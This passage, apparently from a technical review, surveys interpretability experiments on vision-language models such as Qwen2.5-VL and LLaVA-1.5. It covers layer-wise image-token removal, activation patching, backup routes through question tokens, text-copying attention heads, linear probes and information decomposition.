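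In these tests, the depth at which a model needs the image depends more on the kind of visual detail than on the amount of reasoning. OCRBench tasks mostly involve writing down what is in the image, yet they require the image at deeper layers than the college-level questions in MMMU do.

MMMU's flat scores are weak evidence about visual reasoning, though, because the models may not be using the images much. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still scored 45.8 on MMMU without the image in its last 18 layers. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 33.9 without it in the last 24 of 32 layers, compared with 34.7 normally. ScienceQA has a similar problem, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 77.3 with the image removed from the same 18 layers, so the text and access to the image in the first ten layers were enough for most questions.

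The comparison between ChartQA and TextVQA is more useful, since both require reading but charts often require calculation or comparison too. Removing the image from the last four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered its score by 8.7 points on TextVQA and only 0.5 on ChartQA. The gap was wider when the image was removed from the last eight of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's 36 layers. Its ChartQA score fell from 83.4 to 60.0 and its TextVQA score from 77.8 to 22.0. If the late layers needed the image for reasoning, ChartQA scores should have dropped first, so the late recovery that Xu and colleagues found on charts probably comes from reading the labels and numbers rather than reasoning about them.

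Spatial questions fall in between. Removing the image from the last 12 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered its score by 11.7 points on CV-Bench and 6.6 on POPE. CV-Bench tests several skills, and as Shi and colleagues removed the image from more layers, scores on counting and depth fell close to chance, while scores on distance and relative position held up well. They suspect that the model answers many of the distance and position questions from typical patterns in language, as it may on MMMU.

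Removal can also show which layer contributes most to a particular answer, by comparing neighbouring cutoffs. Shi and colleagues calculate

$$R_k = \frac{P(y \mid \text{image available up to layer } k)}{P(y \mid \text{image available up to layer } k-1)}$$

where $y$ is the correct answer. If one more layer of access raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.60, that layer scores 2. They used this ratio to choose training examples that depended on a mix of different layers. With 20% of its usual training data chosen this way, LLaVA reached 97.4% of its full-data performance on tasks that use deeper layers, compared with 93.1% for a random 20%. The same ratio could test the complexity hypothesis directly if someone applied it to questions graded by difficulty.

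### Does copying explain the late need?

In a reading task, such as writing out a street name, the model has to get every piece of the text right and may go back to the image for each one, whereas a yes-or-no answer requires it to determine only one thing about the image. Deleting image tokens during the prefill also removes them from the stored keys and values, so the model can't use them at any step of the answer.

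*VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this idea with LLaVA-1.5-7B. The researchers let the model process the image and question normally, then removed the image's stored keys and values while it wrote the answer. The MM-Vet benchmark has longer answers and scores different skills separately.

| Layers without the image during the answer (of 32) | GQA | MM-Vet, recognition | MM-Vet, reading text |
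|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 36.1 | 23.9 |
| 1–8 | 61.8 | 39.5 | 25.2 |
| 9–15 | 61.8 | 34.0 | 21.4 |
| 26–32 | 61.9 | 35.9 | 22.2 |
| 1–32 | 61.7 | 33.1 | 13.5 |

Removing the image from every layer lowered the reading score by more than two-fifths and the recognition score by less than a tenth. The GQA score barely changed, but GQA answers are usually a single word, which the model has mostly determined by the end of the prefill. So the model seems to keep using the image as it generates text. The table doesn't show at which layers, because removing the image from smaller blocks of layers never had a large effect, and layers 16 to 25 were not tested separately. That range includes layer 24, where Wu and colleagues put the horizon for reading.

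There is also evidence of copying in individual attention heads. In *From Retrieval to Recognition*, Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2-VL-2B transcribe text, tables and formulas. They looked for heads whose strongest attention fell on the patch showing what the model was currently writing. They also used text-only inputs to look for heads that copy words from one part of a text to another. The two searches shared 13 to 17 of their top 20 heads, depending on the type of content.

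Disabling the top 20 text-copying heads raised the model's error rate on text in images from 0.11 to 0.62. Disabling the shared heads did not clearly affect POPE results more than disabling random heads in the same layers. These heads therefore seem to serve copying specifically, rather than vision in general.

Huangfu and colleagues also used pairs of images that differed in a single character. They kept each head's attention weights fixed and replaced only what the shared heads took from that character's patch. This raised the other character's score relative to the original's by about 4.5 on running text, compared with 0.7 for random heads. Making the same replacement at distant patches had almost no effect. The model still wrote the original character, so other heads must also contribute.

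An earlier study, *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2025), reached a different view of how specialised these heads are. It found that disabling the top 20 text-reading heads in Qwen2-VL-7B cut the model's score on DocVQA, a set of questions about documents, from 76.3 to 59.7, while disabling random heads made little difference. The study describes the reading heads as distinct from text-copying heads because only 34.7% of the heads in the two groups combined belonged to both. If the groups were the same size, however, each would share about half its heads with the other. The results therefore differ less from those of Huangfu and colleagues than the descriptions suggest, at least for the Qwen models. In InternVL2-8B the overlap was much smaller.

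Copying explains why a model returns to the image, but it doesn't fully explain why the model does so at deep layers. Wu and colleagues' information score uses only the first token of the answer, yet on TextVQA it doesn't approach zero until about layer 24 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A version averaged over the whole answer also falls in the deeper layers. The model therefore needs the image late even for the first token, so the length of the answer can't be the only reason for the late access. The experiment that kept a random quarter of the image tokens also counts against a simple copying account. If the model fetched each letter from its own patch in the last three layers, losing most of the patches should have done more damage.

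The layer where removing text information does the most damage also varies by model and dataset. *Where Vision Becomes Text* compares a model's internal states on photographs with its states on the same photographs with the text painted out. It then removes the main directions of difference from every token at a chosen layer. In Qwen3-VL-4B, this damaged reading most at layer 18 of 36 on everyday scenes, but at layer 30 on OCRBench. On everyday scenes, the most sensitive layer was layer 8 of 32 in Phi-4 and layer 2 in InternVL3.5-4B, which is 6% of the way through that model.

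These early peaks are compatible with a late horizon, because a model can have information about text from the start and still need it near the end. Removing the text signal at layer 2 also removes it from the image tokens before later layers can use them. In InternVL3.5-4B, the intervention also cut accuracy on a spatial test from 69.2% to 25.0%, so it impaired more than text reading. The larger InternVL3.5-8B needs its image tokens until about layer 34 of 36 when it reads text.

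### Short answers, long answers and retraining

Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, tested the effect of answer length more directly. They used the same images to elicit a multiple-choice letter, the letter with its answer, or a caption. Removing the image early harmed the single-letter outputs least. The longer outputs depended on the image until deeper layers, in models from the LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL families.

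Some of this difference comes from the scoring. An answer with a letter and several words has more chances to fail an exact match than a letter alone. Ghosh and colleagues also scored captions by their similarity to the model's original caption, so an equally accurate description in other words would lose points. Kaduri and colleagues scored only which objects a description mentioned, and InternVL2-76B did almost as well without access to the image after layer 40 of 80. So long answers don't always need access to the image in late layers, though reproducing exact wording may require it.

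Ghosh and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B write a summary, a caption and a line of reasoning before their conclusion. When the models lost access to the image at an early layer, they were less accurate this way than when they answered directly. The captions changed most and the summaries least. The models had to describe an image they could no longer read, and any mistakes could carry over into the conclusion. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) also varies how far into a long answer the image disappears.

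A late horizon could mean that the image tokens need many layers of processing, or that other tokens only use them late. To separate the two, Ghosh and colleagues replaced the image tokens at a later layer with those from an early layer. The captions kept almost the same meaning, however far apart the layers were. When they did the same with text tokens, the captions changed more as the gap grew. This suggests that the image tokens are usable early. The test is less informative when the later layer is very deep, because by then the text tokens may already hold everything needed for a caption.

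How late a model needs the image also depends on its training. Ghosh and colleagues removed the image at a given layer and fine-tuned the models to reproduce the full model's answers. Captions recovered almost completely at most depths. ChartQA answers improved less, and remained well below the original quality when the image was removed early. So training can reduce some of a model's reliance on the image in late layers, but precise reading seems harder to move to earlier layers.

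### Small losses and early layers

The depth at which image tokens seem to stop mattering also depends on how much loss one ignores. Fan and colleagues measured small changes on GQA with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers. They compared deleting the image tokens permanently with skipping them at only one layer.

| Change | GQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 61.95 |
| Image deleted from layer 20 onward | 59.13 |
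| Image skipped at layer 20 only | 61.66 |
| Image deleted from layer 26 onward | 61.91 |
| Image skipped at layer 26 only | 61.40 |

The horizon is at layer 20 or earlier if a loss of three points is acceptable, and closer to layer 26 if no loss is. Both are later than the layer 15 that Wu and colleagues give for POPE, MME and ScienceQA in the same model. GQA has few questions about text, so reading isn't the only task that uses the image after layer 15. The loss on GQA is much smaller, though, at 2.8 points, whereas some models lose almost all their ability to read.

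Skipping the image at layer 26 lowered accuracy more than deleting it from layer 26 onward, even though deletion also removes it at layer 26. Fan and colleagues infer that by this depth the image adds noise. That is possible, but the difference is only half a percentage point, or about 60 of the roughly 12,000 questions.

Fan and colleagues' results for the first layers may explain why Zhang and colleagues measured such a large early drop in LLaVA-1.5-13B, when other studies found that models hardly needed the image that early. When Fan and colleagues blocked attention from the text to the image at layers 1 and 2 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, GQA accuracy fell to 57.41%. Accuracy went back up to 61.98% when they let the text tokens give the image as much attention as before, but moved all of it onto a single image token.

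The choice of image token made little difference in these layers, apparently because the text tokens needed something to attend to and almost any image token would do. When Fan and colleagues tried the same thing in the middle layers, accuracy was 49.42%, lower than the 51.73% they got by blocking attention completely. The middle layers therefore depend on what the image tokens contain. Much of the early drop that Zhang and colleagues measured may have come from leaving the text tokens without image tokens to attend to, although Fan and colleagues measured accuracy rather than probability.

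### Late "review" layers

*Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models use the image again just before they answer. Song and colleagues set the image tokens to zero at one layer at a time, in seven models and on six benchmarks. Accuracy dropped sharply when they did this at certain shallow layers, but changed little beyond layers 18 to 20. In LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and two other models, however, it dropped again around layer 29. They call this a "review" layer and compare it to a person glancing back at a picture before deciding. They did not find one in Qwen2-VL or Qwen2.5-VL.

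Attention maps gave them a second sign of review. They compared the attention over image tokens at each layer with that at the final layer, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{j}\left(\sqrt{p_j}-\sqrt{q_j}\right)^2}$$

Here $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the shares of attention that image token $j$ receives at the two layers. The distance is 0 if the two maps are identical and 1 if no token receives attention in both. In LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, the distance shrank with depth and then rose at layer 29. The rise shows that the attention pattern changed at that layer, but not that the model extracted information from the image there.

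The drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't make clear whether the image is restored at the next layer. If it isn't, taking the image out at layer 27 also takes it out at layer 29, so a drop at layer 29 but not at layer 27 can't mean that the model needed the image at layer 29. The same reasoning applies to the erratic LLaVA-v1.6-7B scores that Xu and colleagues reported.

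The image may well return in later layers, since Song and colleagues found stable scores beyond layer 20 even on TextVQA and DocVQA. If the image had stayed absent, Qwen2.5-VL should have lost most of its ability to read, as it did when Shi and colleagues removed the image from layer 21 onward. If the image does return, a drop at layer 29 could in principle mean that the model uses the image again there.

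But removal experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B show no sign that the model needs to use the image a second time. When Shi and colleagues removed the image from the last eight layers, which include layer 29, the model's POPE score stayed at 86.4 and its TextVQA score fell only from 47.2 to 44.8. When Fan and colleagues blocked the text's attention to the image at layers 27 to 32, accuracy fell from 62.0% to 61.8% on GQA and from 58.2% to 58.1% on TextVQA. The late drop is therefore more likely a side effect of the zeroed tokens, which can still draw attention, than a sign that the model uses the image again.

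## Patching activations to find which tokens carry the answer

Blocking a route from the image to the answer shows whether the model needs that route, but not whether it normally uses it. If two routes can each supply the answer, blocking them one at a time changes nothing, and an experimenter could conclude that neither matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare this arrangement to an OR gate, whose output stays on as long as one input is on.

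Activation patching changes the information a route carries instead of blocking the route. The experimenter runs the model on one input and saves some of its internal states, then runs it on a second input and overwrites the matching states with the saved ones. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the inputs are "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If the patch moves the model's answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", the saved states held information about the landmark. States that encode only that the sentence is in English are much the same in both runs, so patching them has little effect.

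When the input includes an image, a patch can make the two routes disagree. Suppose a model receives a picture of a circle, and the experimenter replaces the states of the question tokens with those from a run on a picture of a square. The image tokens still carry "circle", while the question tokens carry whatever they took from the square. If the model answers "circle", the answer came from the image tokens. This test is closer to the model's usual behaviour than one with a route missing, but it is still artificial, since the routes don't contradict each other in normal use and the model may draw on both when they agree.

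Salazar and colleagues measure the effect of a patch with a restoration score:

$$\text{Restoration score} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{second}} - p_{\text{original}}}$$

All three terms are probabilities of the correct answer for the second image. The model gives that answer a probability of $p_{\text{original}}$ when it receives the original image, $p_{\text{second}}$ when it receives the second image, and $p_{\text{patched}}$ when it receives the original image but has some of its states replaced. Suppose the model gives "square" a probability of 0.02 when it receives an image of a circle and 0.92 when it receives an image of a square. If patching the image tokens at layer 20 raises the probability for the circle image to 0.74, the score is (0.74 − 0.02) / (0.92 − 0.02) = 0.80. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the probability, and a score of 1 means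 "square" became as likely as if the model had received the square. Salazar and colleagues used only pairs of images for which the model answered correctly both times.

### Recognition, relations and localization

Their main experiments tested Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 36 layers, on three tasks. The recognition task is to identify an object, and the spatial relations task is to identify where one object is relative to another. The localization task is to name the part of the image an object is in, such as "left" or "top", rather than to draw a box around it.

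The synthetic images show coloured shapes on a white background, so paired images can differ only in the shape or only in its position. For recognition in photographs, Salazar and colleagues paired pictures that showed different objects but shared a question, such as "What is the person holding?" For the other two tasks, they flipped photographs horizontally, which turned "left" into "right".

They first patched the question tokens at every layer at once. The table shows which source the model's answers then followed.

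| Task | Images | Pairs | Followed the image tokens | Followed the question tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Recognition | Natural | 61 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Relations | Synthetic | 200 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Relations | Natural | 959 | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| Localization | Synthetic | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Localization | Natural | 1,770 | 10.1% | 89.9% |

Recognition used the direct route and relations used the text-mediated route. There were few photographs for recognition, but in Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B no recognition answer followed the question tokens. For relations, the share of answers that followed the question tokens was lowest in the 8B model on synthetic images, at 79.5%.

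For localization, the tokens that carried the answer differed between synthetic images and photographs. A synthetic image contains a single shape, but a photograph contains other objects too, so the model may first have to identify which one the question refers to. Salazar and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it. It doesn't fit LLaVA-1.5-7B very well, because in that model the question tokens carried the position even for synthetic images.

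Listing the possible answers in the prompt also shifted recognition towards the text-mediated route. With the open question, patching the question tokens never made the second shape the model's top answer at any layer, but with the options listed, patching them at middle layers often did. Accuracy on the shapes was 100% with both prompts, so the question hadn't become harder. Listing the options put the word "square" in the prompt, and the model could probably attach visual information to it. Rewording the question without listing options left the route unchanged.

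### The simpler task uses the image tokens later

Patching the image tokens one layer at a time shows how deep into the model the answer still depends on them. A patch at layer 20 can't affect what the question tokens took from the image at earlier layers. If the patch still changes the answer, the model must still be using information from the image tokens after that point.

For recognition, the restoration score for image tokens stayed high into the late layers, and the score for question tokens stayed at zero throughout. For relations, patching the image tokens changed the answer only in the earlier layers. By the middle layers, the information had moved to the question tokens, and it reached the last token later still.

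On this measure, the model uses the image tokens in later layers for the simpler task, the reverse of the shift that Zhu and colleagues inferred from attention. In localization too, the image tokens lost their influence earlier for cluttered photographs than for lone shapes, although finding an object in a cluttered photograph should be harder. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on the open questions fits that expectation, at 55.7% for photographs and 100% for shapes.

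This order makes sense if the depth depends on what the model still has to do with the information. To name a shape, the model only has to move the shape's identity to the last token, which it can do in the layers just before the answer. To say whether a circle is above a star, the model has to find both and compare their positions, so the information has to move out of the image tokens early enough for later layers to make the comparison. Salazar and colleagues similarly suggest that image tokens mainly supply attributes and that most of the combining happens in the text tokens. Late use of the image could then indicate a simple lookup, although their experiments don't isolate the comparison step.

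In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues found that answers to colour questions also depend on the image tokens. They gave nine models pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and patched in hidden states from a picture of the same object in its normal colour. Patching every token at one layer changed 60% to 84% of answers from the unusual colour to the normal one. Patching only the image tokens produced 70% to 101% of that effect, while patching only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers.

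The experiment used one layer in each model, chosen near the depth where the colour in the image becomes a more likely answer than the usual colour. That depth averaged 19.8 of 28 layers in Qwen2-VL-7B and 13.5 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Testing a single layer can't show when the image tokens stop affecting the answer, but in Qwen2-VL-7B they evidently still affected it about 70% of the way through. That model also had the lowest share, 70%, so some of the colour information may already have moved elsewhere.

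### A backup route through the question

The model's answer follows the image tokens when it names an object, but the question tokens also carry the answer. Salazar and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B an image of random noise and inserted the question-token states from a run on the original image. The model then correctly named every synthetic shape and 81.9% of the objects in photographs. With a black image instead of noise, it correctly named 91.7% of the photographed objects.

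This test can overstate how well the model answers, because accuracy on open questions is measured only among the valid options. On synthetic localization, accuracy was 100% but the restoration score was 0.08. For 399 of the 400 images, the model's first choice was "center", which wasn't an option, and the correct position was only the most likely of the four valid options. The recognition results are more convincing, with restoration scores of 1.00 for shapes and 0.82 for photographs.

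The knockout results are consistent with a backup route. Blocking the last token's attention to the image at every layer left accuracy on the shapes at 100% and raised accuracy on objects in photographs by 1.4 points. Blocking the question tokens' attention to the image lowered accuracy by 34.9 points on relations in photographs and 18.3 on localization, but only 2.7 on recognition.

Blocking the direct route sometimes improved performance. InternVL3.5-4B, for example, gained 13.6 points on one set of localization questions about photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the direct route can add noise when the model already has the necessary information from the text.

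Text-only language models also compensate for disabled components, but usually only in part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another increased its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70%. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that compensation was incomplete and varied widely between prompts.

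The backup in Qwen3-VL-4B was nearly complete, perhaps because the model didn't have to build anything new. The question-token states in the noise test came from an ordinary run, so they already held the object's identity. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reached a related conclusion about text-only models in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They gradually weakened a signal and found that most of the downstream components they examined responded in proportion. The apparent compensation came from connections that were already active, not from a backup that switched on when the signal was gone.

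LLaVA-1.5-7B is an exception. Blocking its question tokens from attending to the image cut accuracy on synthetic recognition from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its score without an image, even though the last token could still attend to the image. Blocking the last token instead lowered accuracy by half a point. If this model normally names shapes by the direct route, as the patching suggests, that route should have been enough. Blocking the question tokens may have disrupted the model more generally, or the direct route may depend on earlier processing at those tokens. In this model, the text-mediated route can replace the direct route, but not the reverse.

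### Why the knockout studies disagreed

Zhang and colleagues found that visual information reaches the answer through the question, while Neo and colleagues found that the last token gets it directly from the object. A backup route helps reconcile these findings, because blocking the direct route may do little damage even when the model normally uses it. Zhang and colleagues' result therefore doesn't rule out the direct route.

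The patching results also suggest that a question's wording helps determine the route. Many of Zhang and colleagues' questions listed the options, which shifted recognition towards the text-mediated route in Qwen3-VL-4B, while Neo and colleagues asked open questions.

Backup routes also complicate the removal experiments. A model that loses the image after layer 20 will still answer correctly if its question tokens already hold a copy of what it needs. The information horizon will then come earlier than the last layer at which the model normally uses the image. This may be one reason why recognition has an early horizon in removal studies but depends on the image into late layers in patching studies. Another may be that removal studies often test recognition with POPE, whose yes-or-no questions name the object and so are closer to multiple-choice questions than to open ones.

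Experiments that destroy the image can instead make the backup route look more important than it is. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* describes a test that adds enough noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time to see which ones bring back the correct answer. A component on the backup route could bring back the answer in this test even if the model rarely relies on it when the image is intact.

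Salazar and colleagues never patched or blocked the formatting tokens, such as those that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Kim and colleagues found that one of these tokens was among the main recipients of visual information in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Some of the visual information that seems to be read directly, or rerouted through the question, could therefore pass through the formatting tokens. The finding about depth would still hold, because the information would have to leave the image tokens late either way.

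### Position and colour at the last token

Two other patching studies seem to conflict on the route information takes through the model in spatial reasoning. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave models an image of three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of the middle one. They found that the last token retrieves the answer from the image tokens.

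They then patched the last token with its state from a run with different colours and a question about the opposite side. Suppose the original question is about the left-hand square, which is red, and the other run's question is about the right-hand square, which is black. If the patched state encodes a finished answer, the model will output "black". If it encodes only a position, the model will look up the right-hand square in the original image and output that square's colour, say "blue".

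In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose 28 layers are numbered from zero, patching the last token at layers 0 to 19 left the answer at "red". Patching it at layers 20 to 22 changed the answer to "blue", and from layer 23 onward the answer changed to "black". The last token therefore held the position first and the colour a few layers later. Swapping the image tokens for the left and right parts of the image could still change the answer up to layer 24.

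The swap worked only when it included the background above and below the squares. Swapping the squares' own tokens didn't reliably change the answer. Cui and colleagues conclude that most of the position information comes from the vision encoder, which spreads it across the image. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) reports similar results for individual attention heads. Several heads in the language model influenced answers about direction, but patching any single head in the encoder had little effect.

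The language model seems to have a backup way of finding position too. Cui and colleagues removed the position information from the encoder's output by replacing each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square alone in the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. Qwen2-VL-7B still named the right colour 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Swapping the squares' own tokens now changed the answer at layers 11 to 20, which suggests the language model had computed the order itself. Pixtral-12B seems to depend on this mechanism even when the encoder's output is intact, and it answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly.

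### Position in the words for objects

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied attention sinks, found the text-mediated route instead in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*. They asked questions such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" and swapped internal states between a photograph and its mirror image.

Swapping the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers, but the effect faded with depth, while swapping the text tokens took effect after the middle layers. Swapping only the words for the objects, such as "dog", changed the answer in a narrow band of layers in between. So the model seems to attach an object's location to the word for it, then use the text to work out the answer.

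To isolate the location signal, they placed each object in every cell of a four-by-four grid. They took the object word's state for one cell and subtracted its average over all the cells:

$$\Delta_L(i,j) = \phi_L(i,j) - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i',j'}\phi_L(i',j')$$

Here $\phi_L(i,j)$ is the word's state at layer $L$ when the object is in cell $(i,j)$, and $m$ is 4. Averaging the result over many objects gives a vector for the location itself. When Kang and colleagues used these vectors to push object words towards the opposite side, the median model of the 11 they tested reversed its preference between "left" and "right" in about 64% of cases. Random vectors of the same length caused a reversal in 29.5%. The vectors were five times as long as the word's own state, which may explain why even random ones had a large effect.

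Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, used similar vectors in ten models to find the layers at which location affects the answer. They asked the models which quarter of an image an object was in and gave four options. Changing the object word's state had almost no effect in the earliest layers. The effect generally peaked between layers 8 and 16 in the 7B and 8B models, which have 28 to 32 layers.

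In several models, the same change also worked at the last token, but in deeper layers. In InternVL3-8B, which has 28 layers, it worked best at layer 12 on the object word and at layer 20 on the last token. This fits the text-mediated route, but the vectors controlled only part of the model's choice. When the prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, the change at an object word raised the share of answers that switched to the target by at most 32.5 percentage points more than a random change did.

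*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) suggests how the encoder and text findings might fit together. The encoder's code for position would set the direction that the image tokens carry, and the language model's middle layers would take that direction to the answer. The study's edits to the encoder are compatible with this, but it didn't test the whole chain.

### What determines when the image is needed

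The results of Cui and colleagues and Kang and colleagues conflict less than they appear to. Salazar and colleagues point out that the question about squares is partly a recognition task. Once the model knows which square to use, it still has to get the colour from the image. The dog-and-cat question names both objects and asks only for the relation between them. Salazar and colleagues also mention the difference between controlled images and photographs, but this probably matters less here, because Cui and colleagues saw the same sequence at the last token with composite photographs.

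Answering the question about squares takes more steps than naming a lone shape, but both depend on the image tokens until late layers. The number of steps therefore doesn't seem to determine when a model stops depending on the image tokens, and what it has to retrieve at the end may matter more.

These conclusions rest mostly on short answers to questions the models found easy. Salazar and colleagues tested only three tasks and scored a single answer token. The routes stayed the same when they supplied the start of a sentence, such as "The dog is located at the", but a caption or a long chain of reasoning could work differently. None of the tasks required outside knowledge or reading small print, so the results don't rule out a shift to deeper layers on A-OKVQA or charts.

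The distinction between lookup and comparison may still help explain why reading text depends on the image until late layers. Writing out the word on a sign is more like naming a shape than comparing two positions, because the answer has to come from the image. When Shi and colleagues swapped single layers, a form of patching, reading depended most on layer 22 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If the model reads text by the direct route, this late dependence could come from the lookup and have little to do with complexity. Patching the image tokens and question tokens separately on a reading task would test that explanation.

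## Reading out the information that each layer holds

A linear probe tests whether a fact about the image, such as a dog's breed, can be worked out from the model's internal states at one layer. It does not alter those states, whereas blocking, removal and patching alter them to test whether the answer changes.

### How a linear probe works

Researchers run a model on many labelled images and save the state $h$ of a chosen token at layer $\ell$. They then train a simple classifier on the saved states:

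$$\hat{y} = \arg\max\left(W^{\ell} h^{\ell} + b^{\ell}\right)$$

$W$ has one row for each possible label, and the probe picks the label with the highest score. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, not the model. Each layer has its own probe. If the probes for dog breeds are right on 20% of new images at layer 2 and 80% at layer 12, the breed is easier to read at layer 12.

A probe like this only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a state, so it can miss information that is there. Suppose one number gives the colour of the left-hand shape and another gives the colour of the right-hand shape, with +1 for red and −1 for blue. The probe can read either colour perfectly, but it can't tell whether the two match, because no weighted sum is higher for both matching pairs than for both mismatched ones. *iLens* (2026), which uses a nonlinear read-out, recovered objects and their attributes from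 earlier layers than linear methods could. A linear probe's accuracy can therefore peak in a late layer even when the information was present earlier.

A probe can also be accurate without detecting the information it is meant to test for. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Nodes Are Early, Edges Are Late*, trained probes to read the colour of node A in a diagram. In a pilot, the probes were almost perfect at some positions because they output whatever colour was in the patch, without identifying node A. The researchers fixed this by adding diagrams without node A, for which the correct output was "absent".

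### Stages in LLaVA and Qwen2-VL

In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee (2025) trained probes to read a dog's breed from the last token's state. Every training image came with the same question, which asked for a yes or no on whether the image showed an animal. They then kept the probes fixed and changed the question in one of three ways.

| Change | Example | What stays the same |
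|---|---|---|
| Wording | "show" becomes "feature" | The meaning and the answer |
| Meaning | "animal" becomes "plane" | The structure of the sentence |
| Answer format | "yes or no" becomes "1 or 0" | The question and what the answer means |

If a probe still works after the change, the layer encodes the breed in much the same way. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, new wording made little difference at layers 1 to 4, but replacing "show" with "feature" lowered accuracy by about 40% at layer 13. In deeper layers, accuracy recovered for the reworded questions but stayed low when the meaning had changed. With the new answer format, accuracy rose between layers 12 and 15 and then fell. Yu and Lee take this as the point where the model has determined its answer and starts preparing the output. They divide the layers into four stages.

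| Stage | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2-VL-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in the image | 1–4 | 1 |
| Combining the image with the wording | 5–11 | 2–10 |
| Working out the answer | 12–15 | 10–20 |
| Preparing the output | 16–32 | 21–28 |

Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B went through the same stages as LLaVA-1.5, with the peak for the new answer format at layers 10 to 15. It uses about four times as many image tokens and different training data, but its language model has the same basic architecture, while Qwen2-VL's comes from another family. Yu and Lee conclude that the language model's architecture determines how many layers each stage takes. That is plausible, but Qwen2-VL also differs in image processing and training, so one comparison can't separate these causes.

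The evidence doesn't fully support the names of the stages. A model doesn't need to know a dog's breed to say that the image shows an animal, so the probes track information that the model may never use. The 40% drop from rewording also occurs at layer 13, inside the stage for working out the answer. Because the study used a single easy task, it can't show whether harder questions shift the stages. It does show that their position depends strongly on the model, since on the same task the third stage ends 47% of the way through LLaVA-1.5 and 71% of the way through Qwen2-VL.

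### Information from the image, the text or both

Probes read one fact at a time. Partial information decomposition instead splits everything that an image and a text reveal about an answer into four parts:

$$I(V,T;Y) = U_V + U_T + R + S$$

Here $V$ is the image, $T$ is the text and $Y$ is the answer. $U_V$ is information found only in the image, $U_T$ is information found only in the text, $R$ is information that both contain, and $S$ is information that appears only when the two are combined.

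A toy example pairs an image of one square with a yes-or-no question about its colour. In each version below, the answer is "yes" half the time, so it carries one bit of information.

| Version | Where the bit is |
|---|---|
| The square is red or blue, and the question is always "Is it red?" | Image only |
| The square is always red, and the question is "Is it red?" or "Is it blue?" | Text only |
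| The square is red or blue, the question is always "Is it red?", and a caption in the text names the colour | Both |
| The square and the question vary independently | Combination |

In the last version, neither the colour alone nor the question alone indicates whether the answer is yes or no.

*How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) estimates the four parts at every layer of two 32-layer models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. It uses the average state of the image tokens at each layer as $V$ and the average state of the question tokens as $T$. "Text only" can therefore include information that came from the image. In the last version of the toy case, the bit starts out in the combination. Once the question tokens have taken in the colour, they can hold the answer by themselves, and the bit counts as text-only even though half of what produced it came from the image.

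### Six kinds of question, similar turning points

The questions came from the same six GQA types that Zhang and colleagues used in their knockouts. Image-only information was highest at the first layers and then declined. Text-only information dipped in the middle layers for most types and rose sharply later. The table shows where that rise began and the text-only share of the total at the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

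| Type of question | Rise begins, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Rise begins, LLaVA-1.6-7B | Text-only share at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an attribute | 20 | 19 | 74.5% |
| Choose a category | 19 | 18 | 48.1% |
| Choose a relation | 19 | 18 | 93.6% |
| Find an attribute | 20 | 18 | 97.3% |
| Compare attributes | 18 | 17 | 95.9% |
| Logic about objects | 19 | 19 | 92.7% |

All the rises begin within four layers of one another, and the rise for comparison questions begins first. If complexity pushed the process deeper, it should begin late. This counts against a large shift, as the knockout results did. But both studies used the same types of question, and only questions the models answered correctly, so their agreement is weak evidence about harder tasks. The late rise also probably marks the point where the answer forms, which could be many layers after the model last used the image.

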